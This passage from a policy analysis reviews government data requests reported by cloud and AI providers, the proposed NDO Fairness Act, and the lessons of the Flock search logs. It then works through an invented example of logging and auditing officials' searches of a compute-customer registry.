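| Nothing disclosed | 34% | 96 requests (51%) |

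In the same months of 2024, Microsoft received 173 requests about business customers and disclosed nothing in 107 of them. A year later, the number of requests had risen by a tenth, and the number that led to a disclosure had risen from 66 to 94. With totals this small, a few large investigations could explain the change.

Microsoft also reports that none of the 2025 disclosures involved content that a commercial, public sector or educational customer kept on Azure, its cloud computing service. That statement doesn't cover billing details, so some of the 49 non-content disclosures may well have been about companies that rent computing power. Microsoft also describes business customers in two different ways. The main report includes anyone who buys an Azure subscription, but a one-page summary of the same figures mentions only organizations with more than 50 "seats", or user licenses. Under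 the narrower wording, a five-person AI startup that rents hundreds of chips might not count as a business.

Google, by contrast, counts a cloud platform customer as an enterprise if it pays by offline invoice, so a startup that pays by credit card falls into the general total. Google began publishing a separate enterprise count in May 2020, as announced in *Providing transparency into government requests for enterprise data* (Chavez, 2020). The general total is far larger. Representative Scott Fitzgerald told the House that Google had received more than 24,000 subpoenas covering nearly 54,000 accounts in the second half of 2024.

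Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, gives most prominence to a figure of zero disclosures. According to AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*, the company has not given the US government any enterprise or government customer's content stored outside the United States since it began reporting this figure in 2020. The figure excludes content stored in the United States, disclosures to other governments and all non-content data. Confidential computing can't hide all non-content data from AWS, because AWS has to know how many chips a customer used in order to bill for them.

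Oracle rents large amounts of computing power to AI developers, but its transparency report doesn't separate requests about cloud customers from those about the rest of its business. Oracle (2026) lists 93 requests from October 2025 through March 2026, of which the company answered 75 in whole or in part. It classed 69 of the 93 as "miscellaneous investigation assistance", its category for requests that fit none of its other headings, and only two as search warrants. Oracle states that it provided information only under valid legal process, but the report doesn't identify the legal authority for the 69 miscellaneous requests.

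### AI developers and specialist AI clouds

OpenAI's numbers have grown much faster than those of the cloud companies:

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The figures for 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and the others from its earlier reports. The total rose elevenfold in eighteen months, from 71 to 794. More people use the company's products, and investigators have learned that chat histories can be evidence, so the growth doesn't necessarily mean officials have become less careful. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of the 224 non-content requests and 62 of the 75 content requests, but only one of the ten emergency requests.

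Anthropic reported receiving no requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received 20 non-content requests covering 55 accounts and provided data for seven of them. It also received two content requests, answering both, and seven requests to preserve data while investigators obtained the necessary legal papers. Most of these demands, like OpenAI's, probably concern people who use chatbots, not companies that rent chips.

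The public has much less information about government requests to firms that specialize in renting out AI chips. CoreWeave, one of the largest, doesn't seem to publish a transparency report. CoreWeave's *Privacy Policy* (2026) allows it to share personal data to comply with "governmental requests", a broader term than valid legal orders, but gives no figures. According to the policy, the company collects customers' names, contact details and usage metrics and leaves full payment details to outside processors. An investigator who wants to know which bank account was used to pay for the chips might therefore have to ask the processor, whose own transparency report, if it has one, wouldn't show that the request concerned computing.

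### Secrecy orders and notice to customers

Microsoft promises to notify customers before disclosing their data to a government, except in emergencies and a few other cases or where the law forbids it. AWS and Anthropic make similar promises. The main legal obstacle to notice in US criminal cases is a secrecy order under 18 U.S.C. § 2705(b). A judge can issue one after finding reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, cause a suspect to flee, lead to evidence being destroyed or witnesses being intimidated, or otherwise seriously harm an investigation. The statute does not limit how long an order can last.

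Nondisclosure orders accompanied 32 percent of the US legal demands Microsoft received in the second half of 2025, 1,823 orders in all. That is hard to reconcile with Fitzgerald's claim in the Congressional Record's *NDO Fairness Act of 2025* (2026) that "nearly all" of the demands served on Microsoft and Google in late 2024 came with one. Part of the gap may arise because Fitzgerald was speaking of federal demands on Microsoft, while the 32 percent covers all US demands. Federal authorities obtained 1,473 of the 1,823 orders, so the federal rate is presumably well above 32 percent, but nothing in Microsoft's report supports "nearly all".

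Fitzgerald's bill, the NDO (nondisclosure order) Fairness Act, passed the House on August 31, 2026. It would limit most secrecy orders to 90 days, or one year in cases of child sexual exploitation. The judge would have to read the underlying demand and, in most cases, write down specific facts that justify secrecy. When an order expired, the government would have five business days to send the customer a copy of the demand, and the customer could then ask for a copy of the data the provider had handed over.

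The Office of Rep. Scott Fitzgerald's *Rep. Fitzgerald's NDO Fairness Act Passes House of Representatives* (2026) says notice would come within 90 days. The bill's text is weaker, because a judge could extend a nondisclosure order by up to 90 days at a time with no limit on the number of extensions, though prosecutors would have to justify each one.

The NDO Fairness Act has support in both parties, partly because members of Congress learned that Special Counsel Jack Smith had obtained their phone records under secrecy orders. Representative Jamie Raskin defended those orders as lawful and well justified but still backed the bill. The House has passed versions of it three times, according to *RGS Applauds Third Passage of the NDO Fairness Act* (2026), a statement from Reform Government Surveillance, a coalition that lobbies for limits on secrecy orders. The bill still needs to pass the Senate,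 where Chris Coons and Mike Lee introduced a companion, the U.S. Senate's *NDO Fairness Act of 2026* (2026), in January. Senator Ron Wyden's broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), would also stop courts from sealing criminal surveillance orders indefinitely.

For compute customers, the House bill's reporting requirement might matter as much as the notice. Each year the Attorney General would have to publish, for every federal court district, the number of customers whose records the government demanded, the number of secrecy orders judges granted and refused, and the number of arrests and convictions that followed. Providers can't supply the arrest and conviction figures because they never learn what became of the data.

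### National security demands and reporting bands

Providers are not allowed to publish exact counts of national security letters or FISA orders. Under 50 U.S.C. § 1874, they can report ranges in one of several formats, and the formats with narrower ranges allow less of a breakdown. A company that reports letters and orders separately has to use ranges of 500 or 1,000. A company that combines them into one total can use ranges of 250 twice a year, as OpenAI does, or ranges of 100 once a year after a year's delay, as Anthropic does.

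A compute provider that received no such demands in the first half of a year and 240 in the second would report "0–249" both times, hiding the increase. Just ten more demands in the second half would change that period's reported range to "250–499". The provider also can't use this format to tell customers that it received none.

A range for the number of orders is sometimes more informative alongside a range for the number of accounts affected. For the first half of 2025, Microsoft reported 0–499 FISA orders for content, affecting 33,500–33,999 accounts. There was therefore at least one order, and the average order covered at least 67 accounts. For non-content FISA orders, Microsoft reported 0–499 orders and 0–499 accounts, so there may have been none. Under a similar rule in Britain, it reports demands made under the Investigatory Powers Act in ranges of 500.

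Twitter tried to overturn the US limits. In 2014 it gave the FBI a draft report with exact figures, and it sued under the First Amendment after the FBI refused to let it publish them. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the government in March 2023. The court applied its strictest test for limits on speech but, after reading classified statements, accepted that exact figures could help adversaries learn which services the government was watching and which were safe to use. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

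That reasoning is stronger for a small provider than for a large one. If a company with 30 customers reported a rise from zero orders to two, each customer would have reason to worry, and a guilty one might leave. A spy would learn almost nothing from the same change at Microsoft. The statute doesn't distinguish between small and large providers, and many companies that rent out AI chips have few customers, so courts would probably uphold the ranges for them too.

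Customers rarely learn of individual national security demands. According to Microsoft, the law never allows a company to disclose a particular FISA order. The FBI can forbid disclosure of a national security letter if it certifies that disclosure could cause certain kinds of harm. It must review the ban periodically, and Microsoft notifies the customer if the FBI lifts it.

### Searches that providers cannot count

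If a data center names Halvern as a large customer in a license application, it has submitted that information itself, so no government demand appears in anyone's transparency report. Commerce employees could then look up Halvern in that file fifty times, and the data center could truthfully report zero government requests for the year.

The gap between what provider reports show and how often officials look at customer records will widen if reporting duties grow. An agency that already holds the records has less reason to serve subpoenas, so provider reports could show fewer subpoenas even as officials look at customers more often. Providers could reduce the confusion by also publishing the number of customers they named in mandatory filings. Customers would then know how much the provider had disclosed, though not how often anyone had read it.

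Officials can also buy information. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, argues that Congress should make federal law enforcement disclose what data it buys and how it uses that data. A company that sells market research on data center tenants might hold much of what a compute customer record contains, and officials could buy that information without making a demand on the provider or searching a government registry.

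### The US government's own statistics

Only the agency that runs the searches can fill this gap. The closest US model is ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), which supplied the FBI query counts given earlier. It covers FISA orders, national security letters, Section 702 searches and the circulation of Americans' identities in intelligence reports. ODNI (2026) announced it on April 1 as the thirteenth in the series.

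The government can publish more exact figures than the companies can. For example, it reports the total number of national security letters nationwide, while Microsoft can only give a range for the number it receives. A national total doesn't reveal which services the FBI is watching, so the reason Twitter lost in court doesn't apply.

Even an exact total depends on what is counted. The first report in the series listed 19,212 national security letters for 2013 but 38,832 "requests for information", because one letter can cover several accounts.

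Congress originally exempted the FBI from publishing its query count. The first figures appeared only in 2022, when the government reported that the FBI had run fewer than 3,394,053 U.S. person queries in the previous reporting year. A year later, the government switched to counting unique search terms, which lowered that total by 13 percent although the FBI's conduct had not changed. It also recalculated the figures for earlier years so that they can be compared.

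The report covers intelligence powers, so it would not include an export official's searches of license files.

### European rules on cloud companies

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, limits foreign governments' access to non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. Providers must take technical, legal and organizational steps to prevent access that would conflict with EU or national law. If a foreign court or agency orders disclosure, the provider can generally comply only under an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Without one, the provider can comply only if the foreign legal system requires orders to be specific and proportionate and allows a court there to review the provider's objections.

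Even then, the provider may hand over only the minimum data and must tell the customer first, unless the request serves law enforcement and notice would undermine that work. A company's chip usage is non-personal data, so an Amsterdam data center that received a US demand for it would have good reason to work through these conditions. The Data Act also requires providers to state on their websites which country's jurisdiction their infrastructure falls under and what protective measures they take, but it does not require them to publish how many foreign demands they received.

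Under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 18, 2026, a prosecutor in one member state can order a provider's representative in another to hand over subscriber data, including billing and payment details, without going through that country's authorities. The provider has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. A judge must issue or approve orders for content and for most data about how someone used a service. The regulation covers data storage and processing services only if storage is a defining part of the service, so a company that rents out bare processors could argue that it is not covered.

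This regulation requires better statistics. Member states must record how many orders their authorities issued, by type of data and type of provider, how many of them providers fulfilled, how long the data took to arrive and how many orders the receiving country refused. They send the figures to the European Commission, which publishes a compiled report every year. The first figures are due in 2027. Because the figures will come from the authorities that issue the orders, companies' own reports can serve as a check on them. For example, if German prosecutors reported 400 orders to cloud companies and the companies counted 600, the difference would need to be explained.

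### When search logs became public

All these reports give only totals. In 2025, individual log entries from a search system used by thousands of US police departments became public, which is about the closest anyone has come to seeing what a compute query log might reveal.

Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that read license plates, and police departments can let police elsewhere search their cameras. Each search creates a log entry with a typed reason. Until recently, every department whose cameras were included in a nationwide search could see much of the entry, including the reason. A single public-records request to a small town could therefore reveal searches by police in other states.

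In May 2025, the news site 404 Media used a log from Danville, Illinois, to report that local police had run more than 4,000 searches that appeared to help federal immigration enforcement. Officers had typed reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE" (the federal immigration agency, which had no contract with Flock). Days later, the site reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman, giving the reason "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Police records that emerged in October showed that deputies had opened a death investigation and discussed with prosecutors whether they could charge her. Reporters found the case through the log entry, but they needed the case file to learn the search's purpose.

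In November the Electronic Frontier Foundation published an analysis of more than 12 million searches by about 3,900 agencies. It found that over 50 agencies had run searches connected to protests, and that over 80 had used derogatory or stereotyped terms for Romani people in the reason field. It could not judge many other searches because officers had entered only a word such as "investigation". This method finds misuse that officers recorded openly, often because they saw nothing wrong with it. A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, gave false reasons, such as a missing child, when he searched for the cars of his former girlfriend and her new boyfriend 228 times in 2023, and only the repetition revealed the misuse.

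In response to the 2025 reports, Flock paused its pilot programs with federal agencies. It also blocked searches with certain stated reasons, such as immigration, in states whose laws forbid them, though an officer can avoid a blocked word by choosing another. Flock also introduced a menu of offense types, which gives officers less opportunity to write something revealing.

In January 2026, 404 Media reported that police departments had released search logs without properly redacting license plates, exposing millions of vehicles that officers had searched for. A website let people check whether their own plate was among them. Some of the vehicles belonged to suspects, who could learn they were under investigation, and others to victims or people with no connection to a crime. Flock stripped the logs it shares between departments of details that could identify officers and vehicles.

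That change protects the people in the log, but it makes repeated searches like the Kansas chief's much harder for outsiders to spot. Flock could instead have replaced each officer's name and each plate number with a code that stays the same across entries. Readers could then see that one officer had searched for one car 164 times without learning the officer's name or the plate number.

### Whether publication changes government conduct

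The limited research on whether publishing totals of government requests improves accountability is discouraging. Christopher Parsons, who studied the reports of Canadian telecom companies, argued in a 2019 article that voluntary reports did little by themselves to make government surveillance accountable, in part because companies counted requests differently. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued more generally in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure* that disclosure works when readers use the information in decisions they already make, and when the disclosing organization notices and responds. Restaurant hygiene grades meet both conditions, but a cloud provider's report meets neither very well, since few customers can switch providers over it and the agency making the demands loses nothing if they do.

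The FBI's query count is a useful test of whether publication reduces searches, because the dates are known. Searches fell most steeply in the second half of 2021, after the bureau changed its software and restricted large batches. The public first saw a count in April 2022, so publication can't have caused that fall. It may have helped keep the numbers down afterwards, since Congress was by then watching them, but the court and the Justice Department were also pressing the FBI over the same years.

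Microsoft's experience with secrecy orders suggests a more limited effect. In 2016 it sued the Justice Department and disclosed that it had received 2,576 secrecy orders with federal demands in 18 months, 1,752 of them with no end date. The department adopted a policy in 2017 that generally limited new orders to one year, and Microsoft dropped the suit. According to Raskin, the limit is now three years, and the department can ignore it at will.

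Exact figures together with a lawsuit shortened the orders for a while, but a decade of publishing totals has not led prosecutors to request fewer. ITPro's *Microsoft says it receives thousands of secret data requests each year* reports Microsoft's testimony that it had received between 2,400 and 3,500 orders a year over the preceding five years. The 1,473 federal orders in the second half of 2025 equal a yearly pace of about 2,950, in the middle of that range.

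The Flock entries had quicker results. Within months, state officials had opened inquiries, several cities had ended their contracts and the company had changed its software. Reporters could show readers a particular search and the reason given for it, and local councils could act by canceling a contract. Officials who search a federal registry face no such threat, because customers can't withdraw their records from it. But an agency could still publish a few dozen real entries each year alongside its totals, with names removed and only after the cases had closed. Readers could then judge whether the written reasons were good enough.

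## The safeguards applied to a compute customer registry

### What the proposals ask of providers and officials

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how banking's identity checks could apply to AI computing. The scheme would cover only customers who use about as much compute as it took to train the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4. Providers would track each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold.

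The suggested file on each such customer lists the company's directors and board members. For key staff and every beneficial owner, it also includes aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government ID number. Providers would also record what the computing is for and watch for usage that doesn't match that purpose. They would report "high-risk" customers to the government, such as those with unclear funding or those who request far more compute than leading models need.

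A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. Egan and Heim take care to keep customers' code and data private from the provider, but none of their recommendations covers approval, logging or audits for the unit's own searches.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) would have providers protect AI systems from theft, keep records, verify what customers do, and cut off customers who break the rules. The paper is more restrictive about what the government receives. In many cases the provider would keep the records and release them only under existing legal authority, such as a warrant. Regulators could get general usage figures on request, but the details would stay confidential unless they were needed in an enforcement case or by a court.

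The paper also warns of government overreach, since states would have strong incentives to misuse any access they gained. Leaving the records with providers is a safeguard, but it doesn't protect information that a provider has already sent to the agency. Heim and colleagues mention that cloud companies typically audit their employees' access to customer data, including who looked, when, and with what authority. An agency that receives customer records could at least meet the same standard.

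*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that could halt dangerous AI training worldwide. Providers would log all access under verified identities, and regulators would inspect the customer files and usage logs. Providers that failed in these duties could face fines or prosecution. The plan for customer checks does not include a log of what regulators look at.

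Industry groups mostly criticized the cost and effectiveness of Commerce's 2024 proposal. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud providers, data centers and web hosts, asked Commerce to withdraw it. Commerce had estimated that each identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, while the coalition cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 per review. A bank's review is probably more thorough than most cloud accounts would need, so the comparison may exaggerate the gap. One coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program.

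Voci (2024), commenting for the US Chamber of Commerce, wanted the Commerce Department to drop the identity checks or narrow them sharply, and to limit reports on training runs to the amount of compute and the type of infrastructure. That limit would keep payment details out of the department's files, but the files would still include the amount of compute, which might be what a rival wants most.

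Neither group asked Commerce to log or audit its employees' searches. Voci came closest, warning that new tools for government access to Europeans' data could provoke a response from the EU.

### An invented registry with 4,000 customers

Suppose Congress creates a registry at the Commerce Department with records on 4,000 customers, and 300 authorized officials run a total of 12,000 searches a year. These invented figures work out to an average of 40 searches per official and three per customer each year.

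In this example, reviewing every search for 15 minutes takes 3,000 hours a year. Two full-time reviewers could do that and have about 1,000 hours left, enough for 250 four-hour investigations. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, Commerce expected to need the same number of full-time employees to monitor providers' compliance with the 2024 proposal. The coalition thought that was far too few for the number of companies involved.

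FinCEN can't do the same, because reviewing its 3 million yearly searches of bank reports at this pace would take about 375 full-time staff. According to Egan and Heim, the bureau's 2024 budget covered 350 staff in total.

The compute registry would lose this advantage if AI agents did the searching. If they ran 40 searches for each one a person would have run, the log would grow to 480,000 entries a year, and reviewing every entry would take 60 people.

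In the four cases below, the registry has the safeguards described in earlier sections. Officials must type a reason and a case number before each search. They also need a lawyer's approval to open usage histories or to search for specially protected customers, such as news organizations. The log covers every query, including filters and copies, and the agency stores a fingerprint of the log elsewhere every hour. Software flags unusual searches overnight, and the two reviewers read every entry within 30 days. The Government Accountability Office inspects the system once a year, and the agency publishes yearly totals.

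### An official curious about a famous laboratory

A newspaper reports that a famous AI laboratory is about to finish training a new model. A licensing officer whose work doesn't involve the laboratory wants to know more. The officer can't open the usage history without a lawyer, but can see in the basic record where the laboratory rents its chips and who pays.

The officer enters the number of a real case about another company. If the software checks whether the case file mentions the laboratory, it refuses the search and logs the attempt. But a large laboratory may well appear in several open license applications, and the officer could cite one of those. The overnight check would still flag the search, because the officer isn't assigned to that file and searched on the day of a news report. A reviewer then asks the officer to explain and, if the answer is poor, tells the officer's manager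 and the department's inspector general. A friend in the IT department can't delete the entry without being noticed, because the log would no longer match the deposited fingerprints.

An officer assigned to the laboratory's file is much harder to catch. That person could search it every morning out of curiosity, and each search would look like part of the job. The published totals wouldn't reveal this either, since a few dozen extra searches would be hard to notice among 12,000.

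### A usage figure passed to a competitor

An analyst has a good reason to open a customer's usage records for February, and a lawyer approves the search. They show that the customer ran 4,000 chips until February 26 and then stopped. The analyst mentions this over dinner to a friend who works for one of the customer's competitors.

The reviewers find nothing wrong, because the search was proper and the misuse happened outside the system. The first warning, if any, comes from the customer, perhaps months later, when a rival seems to know its plans. The log becomes useful only after the customer complains to the inspector general. Of the 300 officials with access to the registry, perhaps four opened that record before the leak, and the inspector general can question them and read their work emails. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses confidential business information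 without authorization can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job.

Investigators traced John Fry's leak of bank reports in much the same way, but that leak was already public. A competitor that received leaked customer records would keep quiet about them, so most such leaks would probably never be discovered.

Limiting what the analyst sees is a better protection. Applying the remote-access rule often requires knowing only whether a customer is above the chip threshold, so the system could return a yes or no and require further approval to see the exact figure.

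### A copy of the whole registry sent to another agency

A senior official might tell an administrator to send all 4,000 customer records to another agency to help it investigate sanctions evasion. An export of that size alerts the reviewers, the registry agency's chief lawyer and the inspector general within minutes. If the administrator instead restores a backup on another machine, that triggers an alert only if the backup system keeps its own logs.

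The alert comes too late to prevent most of the harm. The other agency can now search its copy under its own rules, and none of those searches appear in Commerce's log. If it runs 5,000 searches over the next year, Commerce's published total will stay at about 12,000. Commerce's inspector general has no authority over the other agency, and the Government Accountability Office may not look until its next yearly inspection. Commerce can ask the agency to delete its copy, but it can't confirm that nobody there kept the data.

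The system therefore has to block the export. It could require two officials from different offices to approve any bulk copy. Instead of exporting a copy, Commerce could offer the other agency's investigators accounts on the registry, so that their searches would go into the same log as everyone else's.

### A political search that a supervisor approves

A small research group publishes test results that embarrass a government contractor. A political appointee wants to know who pays for the group's chips and asks a supervisor to find out. The supervisor tells an analyst to search the registry and gives an anonymous tip about foreign funding as the reason.

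A supervisor's approval does not protect against misuse when the supervisor wants the search. If the group is on the list of protected customers, a lawyer must also agree and may ask to see the tip. Otherwise, the first independent check is by a reviewer, up to 30 days later. The reviewer may find the tip suspiciously vague, but reviewers also work for Commerce and may hesitate to accuse its leaders. A law could require Commerce to report every search of a protected customer each month to the Government Accountability Office and to the senior members of both parties on the relevant committees.

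Selective searching is harder to prove, because each search has a valid reason and a reviewer who reads the entries one at a time would approve them all. Suppose 40 customers share a warning sign, such as a payment from Macau, and ten of the 40 have criticized the administration. If an official picked eight of the 40 files at random, the chance that all eight would belong to critics is about 1 in 1.7 million, so that result would be strong evidence of selective searching. If the official opened only two files, the chance that both would belong to critics is about 1 in 17, which is weak evidence.

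| Misuse | First warning | How soon | Who learns of it | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity about a laboratory | Software check of the case number, or a flag for an unusual search | At once or the next morning | Reviewers, then the officer's manager and the inspector general | Needless searches by an officer assigned to the file |
| Usage figure passed to a competitor | Complaint from the customer | Months later, or never | Inspector general | The leak itself, if the competitor keeps quiet |
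| Copy sent to another agency | Export alert | Within minutes | Reviewers, chief lawyer and inspector general | Every later search of the copy |
| Political search | Lawyer's questions, or a reviewer's | Before the search, or within 30 days | Outside bodies, if a law requires it | A few selective searches, each with a valid reason |

### How compute records differ from Section 702 data

If a registry has few customers, its published statistics can reveal an investigation. Heim and colleagues calculate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order, needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. Perhaps a dozen customers rent on that scale. If Commerce announced 14 searches of such customers, up from none the year before, all of them would have reason to worry that they were under investigation, and reporting a range might not hide the increase. Commerce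 could publish one total for the whole registry and give the detailed figures only to Congress.

The harm from misuse is also more often commercial. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition calls ownership details highly sensitive and says companies that resell cloud services closely guard their customer lists. It was worried about having to share this information with suppliers, but a leak from an agency could do the same damage. Such secrets can lose their value quickly. The end date of a training run is worth little once the model is public, so a review 30 days after a search may come too late to help the customer. Limits on what officials can see therefore matter more here than under Section 702, where exposing a private message can hurt someone for years.

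Companies are better placed to sue than most people whose messages the FBI searches. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was intercepting their messages or certainly would. A cloud provider knows that a reporting rule applies to it, so it can challenge the rule in court.

Industry comments from 2024 already outline such a lawsuit. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that Commerce had not properly weighed the costs and that the emergency-powers law behind the proposal doesn't reach purely domestic transactions. Voci asked how providers could report on their customers without violating the Stored Communications Act. Lu expects that a duty to report routine facts, such as the amount of computing power used, would survive a free-speech challenge, while a duty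 to judge what a customer's model can do would face closer scrutiny.

A successful lawsuit might shrink the registry without producing any rules on searches. Large companies can also lobby for such rules, but in 2024 they prioritized cost and scope. A startup with five employees is unlikely to be able to sue or lobby, so its protection shouldn't depend on whether it complains.

Congress's strictest rules on Section 702 searches apply to searches for information about Americans, but many compute customers are foreign. The US Privacy Act of 1974 covers only citizens and permanent residents, and it doesn't protect companies. Heim and colleagues note that the EU's data protection law puts fewer limits on data about companies than on data about people. Voci recounts that the US government added safeguards to its signals intelligence after an EU court struck down an agreement on data transfers.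 Those safeguards apply to intelligence agencies and wouldn't cover a licensing officer at the Commerce Department.

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report customers in allied countries to those countries' own governments, which would share some of the information with the United States. An American request for a German company's record would then leave an entry in both governments' files, and inspectors could compare the entries. A simpler measure is to apply the same approval, logging and review to queries about every customer, whatever its nationality, since excluding foreign customers would save at most two reviewers' salaries.

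### Three objections to logging

Typing the reasons for each search takes little time. At two minutes per search, the 300 officials in the example would spend 400 hours a year on it, or 80 minutes each. Waiting for a lawyer's approval is a more serious problem for urgent work, since a shipment of restricted chips can leave a port in an afternoon and some FBI requests for sensitive searches took weeks or months. In urgent cases, officials could avoid the wait by logging a short emergency entry, with approval due within a day. Reviewers should read those entries first, because some officials may call a search urgent to avoid the lawyer.

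A query log attracts spies, but the registry would be a target even without one. With the fields that Egan and Heim suggest, it would contain the home addresses and ID numbers of people who own leading AI companies. If a spy used a stolen staff account, an agency without a log couldn't tell which of the 4,000 records the spy had read. The agency can reduce the risk from the log by keeping it on a separate system and encrypting the written reasons for queries with a key that only reviewers hold.

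Good logs could also make it politically easier to expand the registry. Supporters of Section 702 cite the FBI's compliance rate, and Commerce could cite its own when it asks to add smaller customers or more agencies. The existing proposals already allow for expansion. Egan and Heim want a threshold that the government can lower as training becomes more efficient, though the government could also raise it. Heim and colleagues suggest extending identity checks from foreign to domestic developers of the most advanced AI.

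Leaving out the safeguards, however, wouldn't keep the number of registry searches small. Searches by the FBI and searches of Germany's phone-record system both reached millions a year without officials having to type a reason for each one.

A high compliance rate doesn't show that Commerce needs the records. Congress should therefore limit the registry directly, by writing into law the chip threshold, the contents of each record, the agencies with access and the date when Commerce must delete old files. The drawback, as Lu points out, is that regulators can do less with less information. Congress could also make the registry expire unless lawmakers vote every few years to renew it. Before each vote, Commerce could use the case numbers in the log to show how many searches had contributed to a license decision or a prosecution.
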